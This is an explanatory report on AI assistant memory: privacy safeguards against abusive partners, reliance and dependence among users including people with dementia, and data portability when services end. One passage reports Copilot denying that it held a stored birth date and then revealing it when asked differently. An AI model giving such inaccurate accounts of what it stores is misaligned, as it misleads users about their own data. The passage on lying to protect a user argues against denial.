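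The software should ask for a PIN whenever it is about to retrieve a protected entry, whatever the question was. Asking before every answer that uses memory would interrupt people too often, because ChatGPT may use memory even to suggest a restaurant. Asking only when the question is about memory would protect too little, because other requests can also reveal what is stored. A husband who is refused a list of his wife's plans could ask the assistant to organise her week. In Jarin and colleagues' audit, with the chats deleted and the memories kept, the products revealed a stored detail in 24.5 percent of answers when the auditors set a task that needed it and in 23.8 percent when they asked for it outright.

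An assistant might also notice that somebody else is holding the phone. Yang and colleagues built a system that detects this from the way the phone moves and runs, and separately classifies what the person is doing. It flags an event only if the person doesn't seem to be the owner and the action is risky, such as reading messages or changing a password, so a friend who borrows the phone to watch a video shouldn't trigger it. In a test with 27 people, it wrongly flagged 7 percent of harmless events. If an assistant asked for a PIN at that rate, someone who opened it ten times a day would get about five unnecessary requests a week. Five a week is tolerable for PIN requests but far too many for lockouts. The participants were also healthy pairs acting out tasks, and Yang and colleagues intend the system to keep a quiet record for trained support workers, without blocking anything or sending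 alerts.

Separate compartments limit the damage when a check fails. OpenAI's project-only memory keeps a project separate from other chats, much as Claude's project memories do. But a husband who has the phone can open the project and read it, so a compartment needs its own lock to keep him out.

### Quick hiding, decoys and duress codes

Websites for victims of domestic abuse often have a button that instantly replaces the page with something harmless. An assistant could have one too. It would help a user whose partner walks into the room, as long as no notification about the chat appears later and the app doesn't reopen where she left off. It wouldn't protect her once he has the phone and starts asking the assistant questions.

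A user whose partner looks through her chats can set up a decoy account for him to find. She uses it for recipes and work, and puts what she needs to hide in a second account under a different email address. This requires no new feature, but she has to keep the second account off every device he uses. She also has to use the decoy regularly, because a husband who has watched her talk to ChatGPT every evening won't believe an empty history.

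A duress code would go further. It is a second PIN that appears to unlock everything but opens only the harmless part. The disk encryption program VeraCrypt offers something similar, with one password for a decoy and another for the hidden files. An assistant's decoy could be the user's real memory without the entries she has protected, which would be far more convincing than an invented one.

An abuser can read about duress codes as easily as a victim can. Once he knows that a second PIN may exist, he can keep demanding it, and a user who never set one up can't prove that she didn't. A code that also deleted the hidden part would protect the secret but might destroy evidence she needs in court. The closest design in Yang and colleagues' work is a disguised interface that hides their monitoring system from whoever uses the phone, but they didn't test it with abused people. A provider shouldn't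 release a duress code before testing it with survivors and the organisations that support them.

### "Tell me everything you know about my plans"

The woman who is planning to leave her husband has an assistant that has stored the date of a flat viewing, a lawyer's name and the fact that she is saving money. Her husband makes her unlock the phone and types, "Tell me everything you know about my plans." To the assistant, this looks like a request from her. It could answer in four ways.

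| Response | What he learns | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | The flat, the lawyer and the money | Yes |
| Refusal | Probably that there is a secret, unless everyone gets the same refusal | Yes |
| Silence about the protected entries | Little, if the rest looks normal | Yes, if the answer doesn't claim to be complete |
| Denial ("I have nothing stored about that") | Nothing, until another question exposes it | No |

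The assistant should disclose everything when she is the one asking, because on the morning of the move she may need the address and have no other record of it. But if someone else is asking, full disclosure could get her hurt.

How much a refusal gives away depends on who else would get one. Let p be the probability he gives, before asking, to her having a secret plan, and let q be the share of users with no such plan who would get the same refusal. If the assistant always refuses when there is a secret, then after a refusal he should believe there is one with probability

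p / (p + q(1 − p))

Suppose a partner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the user is hiding something. If everyone with secrets has turned on a lock, but only 5 percent of people without secrets have, a refusal to list memories without a PIN should raise his suspicion to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8), or about 83 percent. If every assistant asks for a PIN by default, his suspicion stays at 20 percent, which is a strong reason to make the check a default for all users. He could still demand the PIN, though.

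Omitting the protected entries without saying so works better because the partner still gets an answer, such as the user's dentist's appointment and her sister's birthday. This can still fail if he already knows about something missing from the list, such as a lawyer whose name he saw on an envelope. And if the model has the protected entries in its context and simply avoids mentioning them, he may get them out by rephrasing the question.

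Denial has the same weakness, but worse. When Jarin and colleagues asked Copilot for a stored birth date, it denied having one, then revealed it when prompted differently. If that happened with the flat viewing, the husband would learn of the plan and have proof that the assistant had been hiding it.

### May an honest assistant deny having a memory?

Many people would say that the assistant may lie to a husband to protect his wife's information. Kant held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding, but few readers have agreed with him. The husband has no right to the information. And if his wife had told the assistant in advance to deny everything, the denial wouldn't deceive her.

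But the assistant usually can't tell which of them is typing. If it denies having the plan whenever someone asks, it will also deny it to the wife, who may have stopped trying to remember the details because the assistant had them. For her, a false "I have no record of that" amounts to losing the record. Other users would also have less reason to trust that answer, such as someone who asks about an old prescription and needs to know whether the assistant really found nothing. A policy of denial would also be hard to reconcile with the honesty standards that Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

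She can get nearly the same protection without a lie if the provider builds it in. Protected entries would sit in a separate store that ordinary chats can't search, and the model in an ordinary chat would have no information about whether this user has such a store. If asked about her plans, it could truthfully reply, "Here's what I found in your regular memory." Every user would get the same wording, so it wouldn't reveal whether she has protected entries. The help pages would explain that regular memory leaves out anything a user has protected. The husband may still draw a false conclusion, as he might from a diary she left on the table while keeping another at work, but the assistant wouldn't have told him anything untrue.

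If he then asks whether there is anything else, the model should say that it can't see everything an account might contain, and it should give anyone else who asks the same answer. It shouldn't add "and that's all there is".

None of this helps if spyware on the phone records the screen, since it will also record the PIN. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) points out that abusers often have access to shared devices and accounts, including their partner's own phone, and have ways to get into others. So when a user first mentions being afraid of someone at home, the assistant should tell her, before she goes into detail, that it may remember the conversation and that a temporary chat wouldn't create a memory. It should also suggest that she contact a domestic abuse service from a device the other person has never handled.

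## When does helpful reliance become harmful dependence?

An assistant's memory can be accurate, private and easy to delete, and still leave users worse off if they come to need it too much. But some people need an outside memory anyway. People with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that often comes before dementia, may forget their medication or appointments with or without a phone. If they don't rely on a tool, they will often have to rely on a spouse or child instead.

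### Trials with people who are losing their memory

Michael Scullin and colleagues ran a four-week randomised trial with 52 older adults who had mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Some used a smartphone reminder app, and the others used an app that recorded spoken notes. *Metamemory*, a review of memory strategies, reports that the apps reduced forgetting and improved prospective memory. People who used their app more also improved more at everyday tasks such as shopping and managing money. This last result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), according to *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program*, a 2026 pilot trial of voice assistants.

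Everyone in Scullin's trial got an app, so the trial can't show how they would have done without one. People who are coping better may also find an app easier to use, which could explain the link with heavier use.

Some smaller studies did compare a reminder app with something else. *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors* (Hackett, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) tested ten people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia in a laboratory. The participants completed more tasks and did less checking with the app than in a control condition. El Haj and colleagues gave 22 people with Alzheimer's disease either a smartphone calendar or a paper one, and the smartphone group missed fewer events. Unlike a paper calendar, a phone can make a noise at the right moment, so the person doesn't have to remember to look at it.

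Relying on a phone can also make a person less reliant on other people. The review *Examining Mobile Technologies to Support Older Adults With Dementia* describes a woman with mild Alzheimer's disease who received Google Calendar alerts for medical appointments, club activities and church services. She managed these events more often than those without reminders, and did so without help from her caregiver.

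The largest trial had less impressive results. Ghani, Thant and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia"*, studied 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment in Spain and Sweden for 18 months. Half received a tablet with an app that reminded them about medicines and appointments and included memory games. The other half received only their usual care. At the end, the app group scored 0.75 points higher for quality of life, on a scale with a 39-point range. They were not significantly better at taking their medicines, perhaps because the trial admitted only people who could already manage them. About 40 percent of each group dropped out, and everyone knew who had the app, so the small gain is uncertain.

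The groups also didn't differ significantly on a test of memory and general thinking. This is some reassurance that reminders don't speed up a decline, and the study lasted far longer than the experiments on offloading with students. Still, the games might have offset a loss, and a short test could miss a small one.

None of these tools was a conversational assistant with persistent memory. The voice assistants in the 2026 pilot come closest. After 12 weeks with them, people with early dementia or mild cognitive impairment reported using more memory strategies than a control group did. Larger and longer trials would be needed to find out whether people who use such assistants also remember more.

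### Four tests for harmful dependence

Dependence is reliance that leaves a person unable to cope without the tool, or that they would reject on reflection. Being unable to cope isn't always a harm in itself. Someone with very poor eyesight can't drive without glasses, but they need a spare pair rather than practice at driving without them.

The most important test is whether the person would, on reflection, endorse their reliance, knowing what they gain and may lose. Most people would be glad never to think about their car's registration number again. But some people will endorse their reliance for mistaken reasons. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) found that one group of adults underestimated how well they would do on a memory task by an average of 18 percentage points. Someone like that might rely on an assistant to remember everything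 because they wrongly think their memory is hopeless.

Another test is whether the user could manage if the assistant stopped working for a day. Someone who relies on it to know which tablets to take could be in danger. This test is better for judging whether a user needs a backup than whether they should rely on the assistant at all.

It also matters whether the person cares about the skill. Many people want to remember their friends' birthdays without a reminder, because remembering is part of being a good friend, but few feel the same about the date their car insurance runs out.

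The last test is whether the provider chooses designs because they keep users helpless. A subscription is easier to sell to someone who can't manage without it, so a provider might, for example, remove a printable list of appointments after finding that people who print the list open the app less often. Profiting from users' reliance doesn't by itself make that reliance harmful, since opticians also earn money from poor eyesight. Users can't usually see why a company made a design choice, so regulators and outside researchers are better placed to apply this test.

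The right response depends on which test a person fails. A person who fails only the outage test should have a second copy of what they need. If they are losing a skill they care about, the assistant should help them practise it. If the provider is making money by keeping them helpless, the product has to change, because the user can't fix that through willpower.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

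Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes the test of reflection almost word for word: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." Its example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. Claude should act differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if it can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can provide that support while showing that it cares about their having other sources too. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid paternalism and moralising, which it describes as disrespectful.

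It is hard to say what Claude can "reasonably infer", because it sees a user's chats and little of the rest of their life. Someone who asks for their mother's phone number every week may know it well and find asking quicker than looking it up.

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised the document around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". The new version also adds guidance on how the model should use memories to understand what people intend and prefer.

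Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that applies well to reliance. According to the passage, a model should consider how a user might respond to a consequence they have overlooked or to more time to think. It can mention the consequence or suggest taking more time, for instance before the user sends an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. A model that privately works out what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment".

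So if ChatGPT predicts that a user would be happier knowing their children's timetable by heart, it is allowed to suggest learning it, but not to withhold it. Anthropic's rule leads to much the same behaviour, though it gives Claude a little more freedom to act on what it infers.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so the model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Even a model that follows its instructions perfectly can't help anyone during an outage, so the provider has to build the backup.

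### Can people learn to offload better?

People who offload too much or too little might do better if they knew how good their memory was. Ngai and Gilbert tested this with a computer game. Players dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order. Some circles appeared in colour for two seconds, which meant they should go to a particular side when their turn came. Players could either remember this or immediately move the circle near the correct side as a reminder. A correct move earned 10 points from memory, or between 2 and 9 with reminders, depending on the round.

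The best choice depends on the player's memory. Let m be the share of coloured circles they get right from memory, and r the share they get right with reminders. The two methods earn the same when a correct move with a reminder is worth

v = 10 × m / r

points. For someone who gets 60 percent right from memory and 100 percent with reminders, v is 6. They should use reminders when these pay more than 6 points and their own memory when they pay less. A person who still chooses reminders at 4 points is relying on them too much.

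The first experiment had 164 participants. Before each of five practice rounds, half of them predicted what percentage of the coloured circles they would get right. Afterwards they saw their real score and whether they had over- or underestimated themselves. The other half only practised. In the main game, people without the training switched to reminders at a value 1.6 points lower than was best for them, compared with 0.8 points for people who had it. The gap between the groups was about a third of the typical spread between individuals (d = 0.35), which researchers usually call a small effect.

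The second experiment divided 416 people into four equal groups to find out which part of the training mattered.

| What people did in the practice rounds | Average error in predicting their own memory (percentage points) | Average distance from their best use of reminders (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Practised only | 25.4 | 2.42 |
| Predicted their score | 28.2 | 2.29 |
| Predicted it, then saw the real score | 17.5 | 1.86 |
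| Also saw whether they had over- or underestimated | 19.4 | 1.99 |

Predicting a score didn't reliably help unless people also saw how they had done. Compared with practice alone, the full training improved both people's predictions (effect size 0.37) and their use of reminders (effect size 0.26).

The second experiment's results call for caution. The table counts errors in both directions, but Ngai and Gilbert had planned to look mainly at whether training shifted people towards fewer reminders. Training had no significant effect on that measure, and people with the full training leaned slightly more towards reminders than people with none. Ngai and Gilbert think the training made some people more confident and others less, so the changes cancelled out. That is plausible, but another study should test it as the main prediction. Ngai and Gilbert also paid a bonus to everyone who scored in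 the top half. In an earlier study without a bonus, similar training had improved people's estimates of their memory but not their use of reminders.

Even so, five rounds of practice take very little time. An assistant could ask a user to guess how many of next week's appointments they can name, let them try, and then show the list. The aim would be to match each person's reliance to their ability, which for some people means relying on the assistant more. An assistant that encouraged everyone to use fewer reminders would harm people who already set too few and miss doses of their medication.

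### Trying to remember before being told

A provider could go further and have the assistant ask users what they remember before it answers. The best support comes from research on studying. In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read short passages and then either reread them or write down what they could recall. A week later, the students who had practised recalling remembered 56 percent of the material, and those who had reread it remembered 42 percent. When the test came after five minutes, the students who reread scored higher, so people may not notice the benefit of recalling while they are doing it.

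This is good evidence that trying to recall something helps people learn it. It doesn't show that people would want an assistant to make them try, or that their memory would improve beyond the facts they practised.

Asking users what they remember before answering would be a bad way to handle most everyday questions. Someone at a bus stop who asks when their appointment is needs the time, and "What do you remember about it?" could make them miss the bus. Even a ten-second quiz before each of ten answers a day would take up about ten hours a year. Quizzing adults this way would also be patronizing.

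The concern about lost skills has some merit, but the evidence for a general decline in memory is too thin to justify forcing people to practise recall. Practice also doesn't have to happen when someone needs an answer, so preserving these skills conflicts less with giving prompt help than it seems to. The assistant can give the time of an appointment straight away and, if the user has asked for practice, test them on the week's plans that evening.

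An assistant should offer to help a user practice remembering when the user gives some sign of wanting this, such as saying "I used to know all these numbers by heart". If the user declines, the assistant should save that answer and stop offering. Providers should also include a setting for practice, since otherwise only users who happen to give such a sign will learn that it exists.

### A student, a parent and a man with early dementia

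A student asks an assistant to help her learn the names of the 30 other people on her course by the end of the month, and tells it one fact about each of them. When she asks, "Who's the cellist from Leeds?", the assistant should let her guess, perhaps with the first letter as a hint, and then tell her whether she was right. Supplying the name every time would not give her the help she asked for. The assistant can also have her predict her score before a round of ten names. But if she writes "quick, he's walking over", it should give her the name at once.

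A parent of three children asks, "When's the dentist?" The right answer is "Thursday at 3:40, for Leo", with nothing after it. The parent doesn't value being able to remember dental appointments and would endorse the reliance if asked. The main danger is an outage, so the assistant should copy appointments into the phone's calendar or produce a list for the fridge each Sunday. But if Leo has a severe allergy, his parents should know what to do in an emergency without looking it up, and the assistant would be right to mention this once.

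A man with early dementia asks five times in one morning when his daughter is coming. The assistant should tell him each time, in the same simple words, and not point out that he has asked before. It also shouldn't wait for him to ask about his tablets, because he may not remember there is anything to ask. The provider has to build alerts that sound at the right time and repeat until he responds.

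Making the man guess could do harm. People with a serious memory impairment may remember their own wrong guess instead of the correction, so therapists often use errorless learning, in which they give the right answer before the person can make a mistake. *The Development of a Pilot App Targeting Short-Term and Prospective Memory* (Nanousi, Kalogeraki and colleagues, 2023) describes an app designed on this principle for 15 people with dementia. It covered medicines and meals, where objects were, and the names of familiar people. If the man wants to practise his grandchildren's names, the assistant could show each photograph with the name beside it and ask him to repeat it, although the student would learn less that way.

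He fails the outage test by a wide margin, and practice won't change that. He needs a paper schedule and a person who will notice if the alerts stop. He is also the least likely of the three to spot a mistake in the record. While he can still decide, he should choose who may check and correct it, and someone should ask him again as his condition changes. Ghani and colleagues renewed their participants' consent throughout the trial for this reason. A controlling relative would also want this access, so the user should be able to see who has it and take it away.

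The assistant shouldn't guess from the chats alone which kind of user it has. Five identical questions in a morning could come from someone with dementia or from a parent who keeps getting interrupted. A saved note reading "User may have dementia" would be a guess about someone's health, and it would be very damaging if an insurer or employer saw it. The user, or a relative the user has chosen, can turn on repeated alerts and simpler answers without the assistant diagnosing anything.

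### Relying on an assistant to say who you are

Users can also rely on an assistant for an account of their own past and character. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*, Grant Blashki (2026), a doctor in Melbourne, describes how ChatGPT summarised his year from 909 conversations, picked out three themes and made a picture of his life in objects, including a stethoscope and a mug of peppermint tea. He found it accurate, but it bothered him that he had accepted it without question when he had done none of the thinking that usually leads to self-knowledge.

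That is one man's experience, and experiments on how assistants change people's view of themselves are hard to find. Older evidence suggests that people are poor judges of such portraits. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, telling each of them that it was based on a test they had taken. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. An assistant's summary may well be more accurate than Forer's sketch because it is based on the user's own words, but the user's feeling of being recognised doesn't show that it is.

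The summary also describes only what a person brings to the assistant. Someone who writes to ChatGPT when they can't sleep, and never on a good day, will look anxious in their chat history. If they then read that anxiety was a theme of their year, they may remember the year as worse than it was. They could check many kinds of fact in a diary or with a friend, but no document settles whether they are an anxious person.

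This is also a problem for the test of reflection. To decide whether they endorse relying on the assistant, a person has to consult their sense of what they value and how they have changed. If that sense came from the assistant's summary, their approval is weaker evidence that the reliance is good for them.

Blashki, a doctor, is excited that software might notice signs of burnout or low mood before the person does, and he doesn't want assistants to avoid the subject. An assistant can point out a change like this without telling the user what it means. It could give the dates of the messages, say that it has seen only part of the user's life, and ask how they see the change. It makes sense to let the user answer before offering an interpretation here, unlike with a dentist's appointment.

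Suppose someone asks, "Was I unhappy this spring?" A good reply might be: "You wrote about stress at work in nine chats in March and April, and I can show you those. I don't know what the other days were like. How do you remember it?"

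## What is a user owed on leaving, or when the service ends?

Even someone who fully endorses their reliance on an assistant may leave it or lose access to it. They may prefer a competitor, the provider may ban them, or the company may close. In each case, the memory stays on the provider's servers unless somebody moves it.

### The cost of starting again

Dorri and Zwick argue that switching assistants gets harder as memory builds up, because the user loses what the old assistant had stored and has to teach the new one the same preferences. If the memory includes relationship troubles or ways of coping with a bad week, leaving is emotionally harder too. They predict but do not show that this will help the leading companies keep their users, and that strong rights to portability (taking one's data to another service in a usable form) will weaken the effect. When Google launched a tool for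 importing memories, Android Authority also observed that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep their history.

Relying on an assistant to remember things also makes it harder to switch, because a user can tell a new assistant only what they still remember. Someone who no longer knows which tablets they stopped taking, because ChatGPT has the list, can't tell Claude.

### Moving a memory by copy and paste

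Anthropic added a tool to Claude in March 2026 for importing memories from other assistants, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. As Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains, the user copies a ready-made prompt into the old assistant. The prompt asks for every stored memory and anything else the assistant has learned about the user, in the user's own words where possible. The user pastes the reply into Claude, which extracts the key information and stores it as separate entries. A user leaving Claude can ask it to write out its memories verbatim, then save the answer.

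Gemini's tool works the same way but also accepts a full chat history, in files of up to 5 GB. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, the tool isn't available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces it for British users.

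An assistant asked to list what it remembers can leave facts out. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, general questions about what ChatGPT remembered revealed less than half as much as questions about each detail. Anthropic's prompt is more thorough than those general questions and may do better, but it still asks for everything at once. It ends by asking the old assistant to confirm that the list is complete, which the model can't reliably do if the software has given it only part of the memory. Asking again about health, family, money and upcoming dates would probably turn up more.

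The copied list also loses most of the information about where each memory came from. The prompt's instructions cover the date of each memory "if available", but not which chat it came from or whether the user said it or the assistant inferred it. "Allergic to penicillin" and "seems lonely" therefore look alike, and because the user gives both to Claude, ChatGPT's guess can appear to be something the user said about themselves.

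Claude may drop some of the memories a user imports. Anthropic calls the import experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Claude also leaves out health information by default, so a list of medicines is among the details most likely to be lost. Users should save the pasted text in a file and compare it with what Claude has stored.

### Why the chats should travel too

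In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested what happens when one model uses another's notes. They gave two small open models, Llama and Qwen, 48 invented histories with 160 questions each. Each model answered from its own notes and from the other's. They also stored the same facts as records in a fixed format.

| What the model read | Llama's correct answers (%) | Qwen's correct answers (%) |
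|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | 37.6 | 47.2 |
| The other model's notes | 47.5 | 33.9 |
| Its own fixed-format records | 84.6 | 98.8 |
| The other model's fixed-format records | 84.5 | 98.8 |
| The full history | 71.2 | 91.1 |

A model's score with inherited notes, divided by its score with its own notes, gives the share of performance it keeps after the switch. For Qwen this is 33.9 / 47.2, or about 72 percent. For Llama it is about 126 percent, because Qwen wrote better notes than Llama did. How much a user loses therefore depends on how well the old assistant took notes. Notes in the fixed format transferred with almost no loss, but Goyal and Ray had designed that format around the facts in these histories, and the details of real users' lives don't fit a fixed format as well.

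They also tried to repair the inherited notes. With only the notes, neither model reached 90 percent of the performance of fresh notes in any of the 48 cases. With the original history, Qwen reached that level in 34 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never did, because it ran out of room before finishing. These models are weak by current standards, but even a stronger one couldn't recover a fact missing from the notes. This is a good reason to import the chats as well as the summary, as Gemini allows.

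A copied memory can also stop updating. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, describe an assistant that keeps a list of someone's important contacts, based on how often that person has met them recently. The list should change when the calendar does. When the researchers exported a memory together with records of what each entry depended on, the imported copy did as well as the original. A copy without those records detected none of the later changes. Both programs in this test used the same data model, which made the move easier than one from ChatGPT to Claude would be.

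### What the official downloads contain

Providers also offer a download of the account's data, which is more reliable than asking the model because the software copies the stored files.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Chats and "other relevant account data", with a viewer | Chats, account details and all memory data |
| Wait | Up to 7 days | "A small delay" |
| Download link | Expires after 24 hours; requires signing in | Expires after 24 hours; requires signing in |
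| If the user can't sign in | A request through the Privacy Portal | No self-service download |
| Use in a new personal account | As a reference file within one chat | Not possible |

These terms come from OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* and *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts*, and from Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* and its page on memory. Meta offers a similar download for its assistant and AI glasses, in either a human-readable or a machine-readable format. Gemini accepts chat files from ChatGPT and Claude, but users can't restore those files to a new personal account on the service they came from.

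Memories can be hard to find in a download. Dash and colleagues identified ChatGPT's saved memories by searching the donated chats for messages to the "bio" tool, which few users would know to do. OpenAI's viewer now explains the files, but the company doesn't say that the download includes the memory summary, so a user who wants the summary should copy it separately.

Work accounts have different rules. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, only the organisation's primary owner can export data, and if an owner turns memory off, Anthropic immediately deletes every member's memories. Someone leaving a job may lose the notes their assistant kept about them, so a work assistant is a bad place to keep the only record of anything personal.

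### What Article 20 covers

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people in Europe the right to receive their data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format and pass it to another company. They can ask the old company to send it directly where technically feasible. The right applies only to data the person "provided", and only if the company processes it automatically on the basis of consent or a contract.

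Under European regulators' 2017 guidelines on data portability, "provided" data includes what a person typed and what the service observed about their activity, such as a log of searches. It excludes what the company inferred from that information, such as a credit score. For an assistant, provided data includes the user's messages and a memory like "Remember that I'm allergic to penicillin". It probably doesn't include a memory like "User seems lonely", or a summary that the software composed from a hundred chats. The assistant's replies are hard to classify, because the model wrote them but they often repeat what the user said.

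Users can still get a copy of derived memories under their separate right of access and paste it wherever they like, but they can't insist that one provider send it to another. Goyal and Ray's results suggest that this limit matters less than it seems, since a good model can write new notes from the chats. But it matters a great deal to someone who has deleted the chats and has only the summary.

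Two newer EU laws might entitle users to more. One, the Digital Markets Act, requires certain very large platforms to offer free, continuous data portability, including for data that users generate through their activity. It covers only services that the European Commission has designated. The Commission can designate services in the "virtual assistants" category, but being made by Google isn't enough to bring Gemini under the rule.

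The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people access to data from connected devices, so it could help the owner of an AI pendant. It doesn't cover conclusions the company draws from the data. The Act also gives customers who switch cloud services at least 30 days after the switch to retrieve their data, after which the old provider must erase it. Whether an ordinary chatbot account counts as a cloud service under these rules is debatable, but retrieval followed by erasure is a good model for assistants.

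### A memory that no assistant owns

Users wouldn't need to move their memory when they leave an assistant if it were stored separately from any one assistant. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes such a system, proposed at a March 2026 workshop that Stanford organised with the Gates Foundation, Mozilla and Amazon's cloud business. Each person has one store of memories, and assistants request what they need from it. A control layer checks what the user has permitted, releases the minimum and logs who saw it. In one example, a family moves to another state, and a parent lets the new clinic see only their child's vaccination records.

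The proposal keeps what users say about themselves separate from what a model infers, so a model's guess could not be mistaken for something the user said, as it can be with copy and paste. Users could also switch assistants by withdrawing permission from one and granting it to another.

The workshop named several obstacles:

- Earlier personal data stores failed to catch on partly because people had to host them themselves and few services supported them.
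- A shared memory still goes out of date, and a mistake in it could spread to every service that reads it.
- The companies best placed to build such a system profit from keeping memories where they are.
- If a few AI companies end up running it, switching could become harder instead of easier.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also each use their own memory format (*Memory Canonicalization*, 2026). Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia proposed an open format in *Memory Belongs to the User* (July 2026), but they acknowledge that nobody has independently implemented it yet. Ferro specified another, which encrypts the contents, in *The ApertoMemory Format* (2026). A format is of little use until the large providers read and write it, and they have more reason to build imports, which bring in customers, than exports. Legislators could change this by requiring any provider that offers an import to offer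 an equally good export.

### How three memories ended

Humane sold the Ai Pin, a $699 wearable assistant, and had told customers that their data "remains yours". In February 2025 it announced a deal with HP and gave owners ten days' notice of the shutdown, according to Engadget's *All of Humane's AI pins will stop working in 10 days*. The pins lost nearly every function at noon Pacific time on 28 February. Humane told owners to download their data before then. According to its notice, reprinted in the forum post *$700 Ai Pin in dead*, it would delete all customer data when the service ended, so anyone who learned of the shutdown afterwards was too late to save theirs.

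Limitless made a pendant that recorded and transcribed its wearer's conversations. In December 2025 the company's chief executive announced its sale to Meta (Siroker, in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta*). The service ended on 5 December in the European Union, the United Kingdom and five other countries. Users there had until 19 December to download their information, after which Limitless would permanently delete their accounts. Elsewhere, Limitless promised support only through 2026, and customers who wanted to continue had to accept a new privacy policy and terms.

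The export was good. Liou explains in *How to Download Your Limitless Transcripts and Account Info* that users could download all their transcripts, chats and, if they wished, audio. Omi, a competitor, built a tool that turns the files into conversations in its own app. But a two-week export period in December is easy to miss for someone who is ill or travelling.

Anthropic's replacement of Claude's old memory was much milder, because the account and the chats survived. The help page gives 9 September as the deadline for exporting the old memory, but not when users could first export it or when the company would delete it. Such a change doesn't have to lose much. When Xu and colleagues changed the model that wrote the memories and kept the original records, at least 97 percent of the answers that had been right stayed right. A provider can run a similar comparison on its own system.

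A smaller company has since shown that longer notice is possible. On 16 November 2026 the AI note-taking app Mem announced that it would close on 15 January 2027 (Moody, 2026, *Mem is shutting down*). It stopped charging customers at once. Notes become read-only on 18 December, but users can export them until the app closes. Mem's guide covers how to move to six or more other apps and what to check afterwards, including attachments and meeting transcripts.

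### When the provider bans the user

A user whose account is banned could lose an assistant's memory without notice, as has happened with other personal records. Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times in 2022 that Google had closed a San Francisco father's account after its software flagged photos of his toddler's groin that he had taken to show a doctor. The police found no crime, but Google didn't restore the account, and he lost years of emails, contacts and photos.

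A provider may have good reason to ban someone from using its model, but this rarely justifies keeping their medication list from them, just as a landlord who evicts a tenant still has to let them collect their belongings. OpenAI's Privacy Portal is at least open to people who can't sign in. Anthropic offers its download only to active accounts, so a banned user would have to make a legal request for their data, if the law where they live allows one. Every provider should give banned users a way to download their data without signing in. It can withhold illegal material and anything a court has told it not to release, and still provide the rest.

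### Death and incapacity

The GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died, and lets each country set its own rules. French law lets people leave instructions about their data. In 2018 Germany's highest civil court held that parents could inherit access to their dead daughter's Facebook account. Most American states have adopted a model law that follows the user's choice in the company's settings first, then their will, then the terms of service. Under this law, an executor generally can't read the contents of messages unless the user agreed.

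This choice matters more for an assistant's memory than for most accounts, because the memory may hold both the date a boiler needs servicing and what the user really thought of their brother. Providers should let users name someone to receive their practical records after they die and have everything else deleted. If a user never chose, the provider could keep the account closed for some months and then delete it, which would respect what most people probably assumed when they confided in the assistant. Relatives could still ask a court for a particular record.

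Incapacity is more urgent, because the user is alive and may need the memory more than ever. After a stroke, someone may be unable to sign in or to tell their daughter what medicines they take. Under the American model law, a person with power of attorney can read the contents of messages only if the document expressly allows it, so anyone drawing up a power of attorney should mention their assistant. The provider should let users choose a helper in advance and limit what that helper can see. It shouldn't delete an account for inactivity without first contacting the helper.

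### Minimum terms

The length of notice should depend on how people use the service. If g is the longest usual gap between visits, e the time an export takes and c the time needed to check it and set up a replacement, then notice should last at least

g + e + c

Someone who opens the assistant once a month, waits a week for the export and takes three weeks to move everything needs 30 + 7 + 21 = 58 days' notice. Mem gives its users 60 days, while Humane gave 10, not much longer than the wait for a slow ChatGPT export. The assistant should also give notice in conversation. If a user asks in December for a reminder in March and the service closes in January, the assistant should say so immediately, while the user can still write the date down elsewhere.

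The copy has to be complete and readable. It should contain the chats, saved memories and derived memories, with dates and sources, and mark which entries are the software's inferences. One version should open on any computer without special software, since a person looking for their allergies in an emergency can't search raw data files. Another should be in a format that a different assistant can import.

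After the service ends, users should have at least 30 days to download the copy, because people often don't realize what they depended on until they need it. Anyone who wants immediate deletion, for instance because a partner might get into the account, should be able to choose it. If the service is sold, the buyer should receive a user's memory only if that user agrees, and users who refuse should get the same copy and grace period.

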